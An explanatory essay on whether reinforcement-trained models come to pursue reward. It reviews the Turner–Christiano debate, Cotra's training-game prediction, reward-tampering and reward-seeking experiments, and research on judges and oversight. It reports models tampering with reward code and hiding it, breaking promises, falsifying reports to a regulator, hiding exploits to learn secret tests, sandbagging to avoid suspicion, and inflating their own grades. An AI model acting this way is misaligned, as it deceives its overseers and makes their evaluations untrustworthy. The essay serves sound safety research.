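More varied training can distinguish between the possible goals. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere at test time.

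### Would aiming at reward score better?

Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 study of learning from human comparisons, disagreed with Turner in a comment under the essay. He argued that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to select policies that choose actions for their expected reward.

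His argument relies on the scores being imperfect. If a grader makes mistakes on 2% of tasks, a model that tries to please the grader does better on those tasks than a model that tries to do the task, and the two can do equally well on the rest. The CoinRun experiment shows that 2% of cases can be enough to change which goal an agent learns. In CoinRun those cases favoured the intended goal, but here they would favour trying to please the grader. The comparison is limited because the coin was visible on the screen, while a language model usually has to infer what its grader rewards.

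Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it, so agents that are good at the task do well too. He also points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making this their overriding aim. Christiano finds the evidence from humans weak, because reward learning is only one of many things that shape human desires. He thinks incomplete exploration would lead a model to pursue the task instead of reward only if the two matched almost perfectly.

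Commenters also disagree about whether a capable agent could avoid being changed by training. Suppose training has taught an agent to seek raspberries, and it can now eat a blueberry for 100 times the reward. Turner argues that the agent might avoid the blueberry because it foresees that eating it would change its tastes. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, answers that an agent able to predict this could also predict the higher reward, and would normally take the blueberry. The answer depends on whether the agent plans using its learned tastes or predicted reward.

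The variety of training tasks may matter as well. Turner notes that in a broad training programme, mazes and sonnets could both strengthen thinking about reward, while only mazes would strengthen a maze-specific skill. *Physics of RL* studies this in a toy model, where reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more diverse the training has to be. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but it doesn't show that real training works this way. A commenter on *Physics of RL* adds that reasoning about reward might help a model discover good strategies and transfer them between tasks, but that more specific drives might be easier to learn.

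A small advantage can grow quickly if it acts at every step. Suppose reasoning about the grader appears in one answer in a million, and training multiplies its odds by 1.01 per step. It would appear in half of all answers after about 1,400 steps, and R1-Zero's training took 10,400. But with 512 answers per step, such reasoning would at first appear only about once every 2,000 steps, so most early updates would have no examples of it to strengthen. Its frequency after pretraining is therefore important.

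*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that rival theories share this logic. A model that pursues reward itself, one that acts on a collection of habits and one that has an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this approach leaves out many of the concrete ways motivations can arise.

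### Does the algorithm decide the matter?

Some systems are designed to pursue reward. A chess program that searches through possible moves and plays the one with the best predicted result chooses actions for their expected reward. Turner's argument doesn't apply to such programs, which he excludes in a later note.

However, the type of training algorithm alone doesn't settle the question. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple network to pull one of two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until more training changes its parameters. Suppose the same kind of algorithm trains another network that receives its past rewards as input, and the reward moves repeatedly during training. This network can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and it will then do so even with its parameters frozen.

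A coding model that runs tests, reads the results and tries again is closer to the second network than to the first.

Part of this debate is older than Turner's essay. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished the training algorithm, which they called the base optimizer, from a mesa-optimizer, their term for a trained network that itself searches for plans that serve some objective. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. They also noted that a system can behave in a way that maximises an objective without being an optimizer.

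Chris van Merwijk commented under Turner's essay that the 2019 paper already contained the essay's basic point. Turner replied that the paper treats reward as an objective, while he sees it as a schedule of updates. Van Merwijk considered this a difference in terminology, and he has a good case about the distinction between training and the model's own goals. But Turner also predicts which goals are likely to develop, and that prediction needs separate evidence.

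### What follows from "training incentivises X"

If "incentive" is meant in the selection sense, a developer can check the claim that training on user ratings gives a chatbot an incentive to flatter people. The developer measures how often the chatbot flatters people before and after an update. If flattery has become more common, more training of the same kind will probably increase it further, at least for a while. These measurements don't show whether the chatbot wants approval. They also don't establish how it will behave in situations unlike those in training, as the coin-collecting agent shows.

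In the causal-diagram sense, the claim means that the chatbot's answers can contain flattery and that flattery can affect ratings. This is a good reason to change the rating system before training begins. But the chatbot may never learn to flatter, or may learn to give honest answers that earn equally high ratings. The absence of such an incentive doesn't guarantee safety either, because an update on one task can change behaviour on another.

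If training gives a chatbot incentives in the motive sense, so that it flatters to get good ratings, it should stop if it learns that its raters dislike flattery and try whatever it believes they like instead. A chatbot that flatters only out of habit may not react to this information. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about its evaluator while keeping the task the same.

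## Do trained models come to pursue the score itself?

Suppose two coding models pass their tests, but one aims to write a working program and the other aims to get the grader's approval. As long as the grader rewards working programs, both models write the same code and earn the same reward. Their scores therefore don't show which goal each model has, and training on those scores doesn't favour either goal.

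A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of whether it pursues the score. Many current models write out their thinking before they answer, and some of it mentions reward. Turner points out that when a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it might only mean that it is trying to do well. It might also be repeating text about AI from its training data, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

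People often use "reward hacking" for three different behaviours. If a model has to write a sorting function and hard-codes the answers to the tests, it is gaming the specification, which may be just a habit. If it chooses how to write the function according to what it believes the grader rewards, it is reward-seeking, even if the function is excellent. If it edits the program that records its score, it is reward tampering.

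### Cotra's prediction

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) considers a plan to use human feedback to train one powerful model on many difficult tasks at once, such as software development and novel-writing. Cotra expected such a model to "play the training game", which means working out what would earn the most reward and doing that. This was a prediction about behaviour, and Cotra took no position on whether the model would value reward for its own sake.

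Like Christiano's reply to Turner, the argument relies on evaluators making mistakes, which a model can exploit to score higher than one that is always honest. The essay's *Appendices*, published on the blog Cold Takes, go through several possible remedies and explain why Cotra doubts they would work.

One remedy is to use better-informed evaluators. The model might answer questions from young children while older children judge its honesty, then answer the older children while teenagers judge it, and so on. Developers would hope that the model learns to be honest with everyone, in case someone better informed is checking. But they would eventually have no better-informed people left to use as evaluators. The model could then behave as if the best available evaluators were always watching, and exploit the mistakes that even they make.

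Another remedy is to vary the tasks and the evaluators, so that individual biases cancel out. Cotra thinks this could make matters worse. A simple habit such as "do something reasonable" may work nearly every time in a narrow set of tasks, but in a very varied set with many traps, a model would get more reward by working out how to maximize it in each case.

Cotra considered tampering more speculative. A model might edit the record of its actions or change the scores people enter. But people would probably punish this heavily if they found out, the opportunities might be rare, and flattery might be easier.

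At the time, Cotra thought that experiments could provide little evidence about the prediction, because models weren't yet aware enough of their own training to play the game. The appendices compare this to aliens studying mice to find out whether they should fear humans. As evidence, Cotra wanted researchers to repeatedly predict the specific way a model would fail to use an ability that its reward favoured.

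### Turner's revised view

Turner later divided the argument of *Reward is not the optimization target* into three claims. One conceptual claim is that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce a model that pursues reward. Another is that the reward functions developers use in practice do not represent goals. The third claim is a prediction that models trained with reinforcement learning won't mainly try to maximise their reward signal.

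Turner has given up one of his arguments for the prediction. In 2022 he argued that a system would have no information about reward early in training, and so would form other goals first. But language models are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that a model might apply to itself the stereotype of an AI that always chases reward, and that training a model to have a particular priority looks easier than he once expected.

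He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a reward optimizer. His original test was only whether an agent reliably chooses reward over completing the task. In the newer, stricter version, the model must make that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and it must have acquired the tendency from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them.

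Because of the last condition, a model that did whatever it thought the grader liked, but never deceived the grader or tampered with the scoring system, would not count as a reward optimizer on this test.

### Tampering with the reward

Turner supports his prediction by citing an experiment by Denison and colleagues, reported in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). The researchers trained a model in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, which it could edit to raise its reward. They never trained it in this last environment.

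The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also covered up the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Turner gives 8 in 33,000, which is much closer to Anthropic's count of cover-ups than of tampering. By either figure, tampering was rare but more common than in the comparison model, whose true rate is very unlikely to be above 0.003%.

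The researchers had made tampering easier than usual by rewarding dishonesty, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a private scratchpad for making plans. A rate of 0.14% under these conditions fits Turner's view that models of that time had little interest in tampering. But the experiment also shows that rewarding minor cheating can make a model more likely to try a serious form that nobody rewarded. When the researchers later trained the model not to flatter users, it tampered much less often, though still more often than the comparison model.

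The counts don't reveal the motive. A general habit of cheating could lead to the same edits as a desire for reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to separate habit from motive by changing what AI models believed about their graders. A "belief" here is information from training that the model can recall and act on. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

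The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers left out examples of an AI acting on this information, because the model might have just imitated them.

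The researchers included the users because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, the models tended to assume that other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and wrote comprehensions. Giving the two parties opposite preferences blocks this inference.

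The accompanying blog post, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where f is the feature, G is the grader, D is the other party, and "rate" is the share of the model's outputs that have the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of 0, and one that sided with the users would have a negative gap.

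A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers usually convert each rate p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. In log-odds, the gap in the example is about 2.2.

### The gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The documents covered four parties, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The researchers trained 36 new models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions.

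Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth varied by test. On short Python tasks, the researchers put the probability that the gap had grown at over 99% for each opponent. On a test that combined coding with a moral dilemma, they put it at 17% when the opponent was the users.

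It does little harm if a model writes for-loops to please a grader. The researchers therefore ran a similar experiment on honesty, with a task that the model could finish only by using a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reverse this. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

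| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was about the same as its rate of broken promises before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it more deceptive. The large change came in the other copy, which mostly kept its promise even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promise much less often than they had at the start. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general, whichever party favoured it.

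In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The difference was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it stopped there. It makes the promise and uses the tool anyway. A single selected transcript doesn't show how common this reasoning is, but it does show that the model can notice the conflict and choose to satisfy the grader.

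### Checks on models with known habits

Nobody knows in advance what an o3 checkpoint is trying to do, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over them.

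The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader. They may be right, but that would make one positive gap poor evidence of what a model mainly pursues. Comparing two versions of the same model is more reliable, because any general bias in the documents affects both.

Redwood Research supplied two more models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to edit unit tests instead of solving problems. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted cheating more strongly.

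A model that had learned one way to cheat, editing tests, also became more responsive to a grader's taste in coding style. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain this, because the documents never mentioned them.

### Other explanations for the gap

The late o3 checkpoint may simply be better at remembering the documents, which it mentioned more often in its reasoning. When the researchers counted only the answers in which the model recalled a preference correctly, the grader gap still grew, but few answers from the early checkpoint were left to compare. The gap also grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length.

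A harder problem with the coding-style results is that the models' reasoning almost never mentioned what the users, the leadership or EU law preferred. A model that remembers only the grader's preferences isn't choosing between the grader and the users, so part of the gap may reflect whose preferences the model remembers while writing code. Reinforcement learning could well have caused that too, and the output would please the grader either way, but it is a weaker finding than a deliberate choice against the users. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely connected to code than a grader is, but they have not yet done so.

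They also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, which takes fewer resources. Both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not consistently favour it more. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one, while the gap between the grader and the leadership was 50 and 48. When the preferences were in other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

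The researchers blame the prompts for the missing trend. In some transcripts, the model identified the stated conflict as a test and chose the answer it predicted the testers wanted to see. The size of the gap also depended on where the preferences appeared in the prompt. These are good reasons to distrust the method. The researchers also treat the missing trend itself as evidence that the method failed, because they expected reward-seeking to rise. That argument assumes that reward-seeking rises, which is the point in dispute, so the case for a rise depends mostly on the experiments with documents.

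Those experiments cover one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers adjusted the documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, they could not be sure whether it was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

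The grader gap also doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. A model that values approval for its own sake would have the same gap as one that pleases the grader so that developers leave its other goals alone.

### Grader awareness in newer models

Højmark and colleagues summarise several reports from 2026 of released models, or earlier versions of them, thinking about their graders. Anthropic found that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

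Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's activations distinguished training environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and that this distinction grew during training. To test cause and effect, researchers altered the activations to counteract the model's representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so its information about the grader had been contributing to its score.

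METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. It gave up some of its score to avoid being caught, so its beliefs about the people checking its work influenced its choice more than the score did.

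Højmark and colleagues treat Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model can think about its grader at length without acting on those thoughts.

### Guessing the purpose of the test

People in psychology experiments often guess what the experimenter is looking for and behave accordingly. Psychologists call the cues they guess from "demand characteristics". Someone playing a prison guard in a study of cruelty might act cruelly because the researchers seem pleased when he does, even if he isn't a cruel person and has no plan of his own.

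Something similar may happen to language models. Their training data includes descriptions of graders, reward models and safety tests, so they can guess what an evaluator wants. Good guesses earn more reward, so training makes the guessing more common. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that the share of transcripts in which the model explicitly discussed being evaluated rose from 2.0% in the earliest o3 checkpoint they studied to 20.6% in the latest.

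This account is an alternative to the idea that the model is scheming, meaning that it has a hidden goal and behaves well to protect it. It is compatible with the finding of reward-seeking, because a model that guesses what the grader wants and supplies it meets Højmark and colleagues' definition. The account mainly explains where reward-seeking could come from, and it is consistent with what Turner concedes, that models know about reward before reinforcement learning starts.

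The two accounts predict different behaviour when nothing suggests a test. A model that only responds to cues should stop thinking about graders, while a schemer should keep pursuing its goal. The o3 results can't show which account is right, because every task resembled an evaluation. The researchers added ten tasks with ethical conflicts partly because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading.

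If the guessing happens only in situations that look like tests, the main harm is that tests would make a model seem better behaved than it is. If it has become a general habit, people who use the model for ordinary work may get answers designed to satisfy a grader even though there is none.

### What happens to Turner's claims

The experiments don't affect Turner's two conceptual claims. Even if every o3 checkpoint pursued its grader's approval, that would be a fact about o3's training, not part of the definition of reinforcement learning.

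His prediction is harder to defend. The late checkpoint became more sensitive to the grader during ordinary training for ability, and the documents described the grader's preferences but contained no instruction to follow them. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise, even though that meant giving up the tool it needed to finish the task. This resembles choosing reward over the task, but a well-behaved model would also keep its promise, so the result isn't clear evidence of pursuing reward.

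Turner's strict test also requires the model to try to influence the reward signal. Choosing for-loops or keeping a promise does not do that, so these results do not contradict his prediction. His 2022 expectation that any goals related to reward would be weak and secondary is harder to defend, because in the promise task, changing what the late checkpoint believed about its grader and its developers shifted its behaviour by 78 points.

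Cotra's prediction fits the trend better, since it concerned behaviour and did not require the model to value reward for its own sake. Cotra also predicted that a model would deceive its evaluators whenever this was advantageous and it could avoid detection, which Højmark and colleagues did not test. A more direct test of both views would use a task that both users and developers want finished, and a grader that the model believes will reward it for leaving the task undone.

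## How can evaluators no more capable than the model improve it?

To improve a model, an evaluator only has to pick the better of two attempts more often than chance. It doesn't have to do the task better than the model, because the model produces the attempts, and random sampling makes some better than others. The evaluator can therefore be a person or system of about the same ability, or even a second copy of the model being trained.

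### How accurate does the judge have to be?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. It gives two independent answers, and a judge picks one. Both answers are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%. The judge's choice matters only in the other 48%, where exactly one answer is right. If the judge picks the right answer in 70% of those cases, the chosen answer is right 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.7 = 69.6% of the time.

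Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and q the probability that the judge picks the right answer when exactly one is right. The chosen answer is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Subtracting p gives

gain = 2p(1 − p)(q − 0.5)

At q = 0.5, the judge does no better than a coin toss and the gain is zero. At q = 0.4, accuracy falls from 60% to 55.2%.

The expression for the gain from choosing also applies to training. In the one-parameter model, with A as the right answer, suppose the chosen answer gets a reward of 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5. If both answers are the same, their contributions to the gradient estimate cancel. If they differ, the pair contributes +0.5 when the judge is right and −0.5 when it is wrong. The average contribution is therefore 2p(1 − p)(q − 0.5). On average, training makes the right answer more probable if q is above 0.5 and less probable if q is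 below 0.5.

The formula applies to one question at a time. A model with an overall accuracy of 60% might always get the same 60% of questions right and fail the rest. Its two answers to any question would then be both right or both wrong, so even a perfect judge could not improve the model by choosing between them. The judge's accuracy can also vary between questions. If q is 0.9 on two thirds of the questions and 0.3 on the others, the average is 0.7, but training still makes the model worse on a third of the questions.

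### Where the judge's advantage comes from

Judging an answer may be easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku takes search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. The judge can also spend more time than the model did, or use tools such as a calculator. The programs that scored R1-Zero could not have solved any of the mathematics problems, but they could compare its answers with the correct ones.

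Extra time can help even if the judge has no special skill. Suppose the judge is a copy of the model that solves the problem again, picks the answer that matches its own, and chooses at random if neither does. If wrong answers never match each other, q is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If there is only one possible wrong answer, q is 0.6. Both are above 0.5, so the extra attempt helps. But if the model gets a question with one possible wrong answer right only 30% of the time, q is 0.3, and the extra attempt makes things worse.

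Comparing two options directly can also be more accurate than scoring each one separately. Suppose an evaluator is estimating whether a cup of coffee today will make someone happier in a year. The true difference is 1 point, and each separate estimate of the person's happiness has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives the right order only about 53% of the time. A direct comparison that cancels most of the shared uncertainty, leaving an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, gives the right order about 69% of the time.

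An evaluator can sometimes see the results of an answer before scoring it, for example by running a program. But the consequences of a decision about medical research may take 40 years to appear, so the evaluator has to predict them. Training can average out random errors in these predictions, but if the evaluator consistently prefers the wrong decision, more training will make the model choose that decision more often. Training can make a model better than its evaluator at producing answers, but it can't correct the evaluator's systematic mistakes about which answers are good. Proposals for going further also improve the evaluator, and they depend on repeating the process over many rounds.

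### On which tasks is judging easier?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. They defined the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where f is the model that answers, g is the model that checks, and J is the average true score. When f and g are the same, the model checks its own work. In the worked example, the gap is 9.6 percentage points. Song and colleagues also divided the gap by the room left for improvement, which gives 9.6/40 = 24% in the example. This makes strong and weak models easier to compare, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point.

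They sampled 128 answers per question from base models of several families and sizes. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method of checking, even though they got a fair number of answers right. Medium and large models did gain when they wrote out their reasoning before judging, and the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Trivia and small sudoku puzzles gave a different picture. For Qwen-2 models, the results were:

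| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The trivia gaps come from the better of two filters. Song and colleagues suggest that asking a model to check its answer to a trivia question adds little because the model has either learned the fact or it hasn't. Only the largest model benefited on sudoku, even though the puzzle seems ideal for self-checking. Checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and the researchers think the models had probably seen much less sudoku checking than mathematics checking in pretraining. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore be too hard for a particular model to check.

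A later paper, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), complicates the finding about facts. Eight open models trained on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. More training usually closed this gap, but it reopened when the models then trained on unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to produce answers faster than the ability to recognise them.

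The researchers found a similar gap for real facts in OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The model was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. But when judging given scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. If it judged a correct and a false score separately, and a coin toss settled ties, it would pick the correct one about 84% of the time.

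This is consistent with the trivia result because the two studies used different false answers. Davidson and colleagues altered the correct scores, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes. A model that misremembers a score will probably also accept that wrong score when someone proposes it. The model's own mistakes matter more for training because those are the answers a judge has to compare.

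Models can also misjudge facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both versions as correct. A judge that accepts both can only guess which is current.

### Does training improve the judge too?

If a copy of the model is the judge, we might hope that better answers and better judgement would develop together. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this by training three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in two ways. One version of each model earned reward for solving problems and the other for correctly judging its own solutions. The researchers then tested their answers on six sets of problems and their verdicts on another model's solutions:

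| Model size | Verdicts before training | Trained to | Correct answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | solve | 20.2% | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | judge | 21.7% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | solve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | judge | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | solve | 38.9% | 68.8% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | judge | 38.4% | 69.5% |

Training to judge produced about as many correct answers as training to solve, and the answers were shorter. For the largest model, they used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve judgement to the same degree. The table supports this for the two smaller models, but training the largest one to solve improved its verdicts almost as much as training it to judge.

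In both versions, a program with the right answers supplied the reward, so the models did not improve through their own judgement alone. But the experiment shows that practice in judging answers can make a model better at producing them. It also gives developers a reason to test a judge again after training, instead of assuming that it has improved as much as the model.

### Shared blind spots

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, and with seven judges this rises to 87.4%. But copies of one model may all be wrong about the same pairs of answers. If a judge is always right about 70% of pairs and always wrong about the rest, the majority vote of a thousand copies is still right only 70% of the time.

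Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of tasks to see which ones work well as judges of each other. They considered a system in which one model keeps answering a question until a second model accepts an answer. With unlimited attempts, the system's accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are correct. Their measure of the benefit is therefore

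gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (accuracy of the model that answers)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers. If the judge also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, about 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 17 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only about 3 points.

Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more when another model from the same family judged them, and most when the judge came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging themselves, and they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. In general, the more the judge's own answers resembled those of the model it was judging, the smaller the gain.

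Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why the newer models gained so little from checking their own answers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If these models were already checking their work, a separate check would have fewer mistakes left to find. This explanation and blind spots could both be true, because the mistakes a model misses on its first check are likely to be ones it has trouble seeing.

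A judge may also favour its own work, which researchers call self-preference. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. Those scores could reflect general leniency, so a better test compares how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) did this with difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worst at finding errors in its own solutions.

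The higher acceptance rate is consistent with self-preference, though Gemini might find its own style easier to follow. Its failure to find its own errors is weaker evidence, because GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to detect. Both judges more easily spotted mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models.

A judge from another company reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash questions about stock-market prices, and each model was over 90% accurate. Both models failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If each model were wrong on 10% of questions, the second would miss a tenth of the first one's errors if their errors were independent, and a fifth if they failed together twice as often. Some questions may be harder for every model, but whatever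 the cause, a developer who relies on the second model to catch mistakes will miss more of them.

### When a model's grade is its own reward

A copy of the model is a particularly bad evaluator if training rewards it for giving high scores. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

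The researchers trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model wrote an answer, graded it from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In a second, the model also graded its answer, but an external check set the reward. In the control condition, it gave no grade.

When Llama's own grades set its reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control version. The update treats the grade as part of the model's output, so it can reinforce a high grade regardless of the summary's quality. For example, if the baseline is 0.2, any answer with a grade of 1 has an advantage of 0.8, and the update makes both the answer and the high grade more likely.

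On summaries, the grades averaged about 0.92 higher than the external scores when the grades set the reward, and about 0.55 higher when they did not. Africa and Ting treat the 0.55 as overconfidence, but the external score measured how much of the wording matched a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could score low. The difference between the two conditions is more informative, because they used the same grading prompt in both and changed only the source of the reward.

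Grade inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, for film reviews, which each had a clear right answer. It also didn't always stop the model from learning. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

A developer can prevent this by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge, or by rewarding the judge for accuracy. Having the judge choose the better of two answers also helps, because it can't prefer both. The model could still learn to write answers that fool a frozen judge, as in the over-optimisation described earlier. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even if they did not affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developer releases it. Their experiment did not test for this.

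### What the model knows and the evaluator doesn't

Two systems can be equally capable in general and still know different things. If the model knows something important about its answer that the evaluator doesn't, the evaluator may give a bad answer a high score. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem. In Paul Christiano's example, a model asked for original art copies an obscure painting from its training data. An evaluator who has never seen the painting might reasonably give the copy a high score. Knowing how the model made the picture would help the evaluator catch the copying, but better taste or more skill at painting would not.

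Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more abstract example, in which the task is to produce a random string of characters. A model could instead choose a random x, put 111 in front of it, apply a scrambling function, and output the result. The evaluator sees only the final string and can't tell that the model started from a pattern. This is a problem even if the evaluator is more intelligent than the model.

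Training can create such differences in knowledge. Over many updates, the model learns patterns from its data and earlier scores, while an evaluator with no record of that training judges each answer using its existing knowledge. Even an evaluator that can inspect the training data may not find the same patterns. A frozen copy of the current model starts with the same parameters, but it doesn't have access to the first copy's reasoning before it answered.

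One remedy is to show the evaluator how the model arrived at its answer. If the model had looked up paintings with a search tool, the search records could reveal the copying. But if it had memorised the painting in its parameters, the evaluator would have to interpret the model's internal computations. Arbital notes that this requires some understanding of how the particular model works, and that a more general solution would be better.

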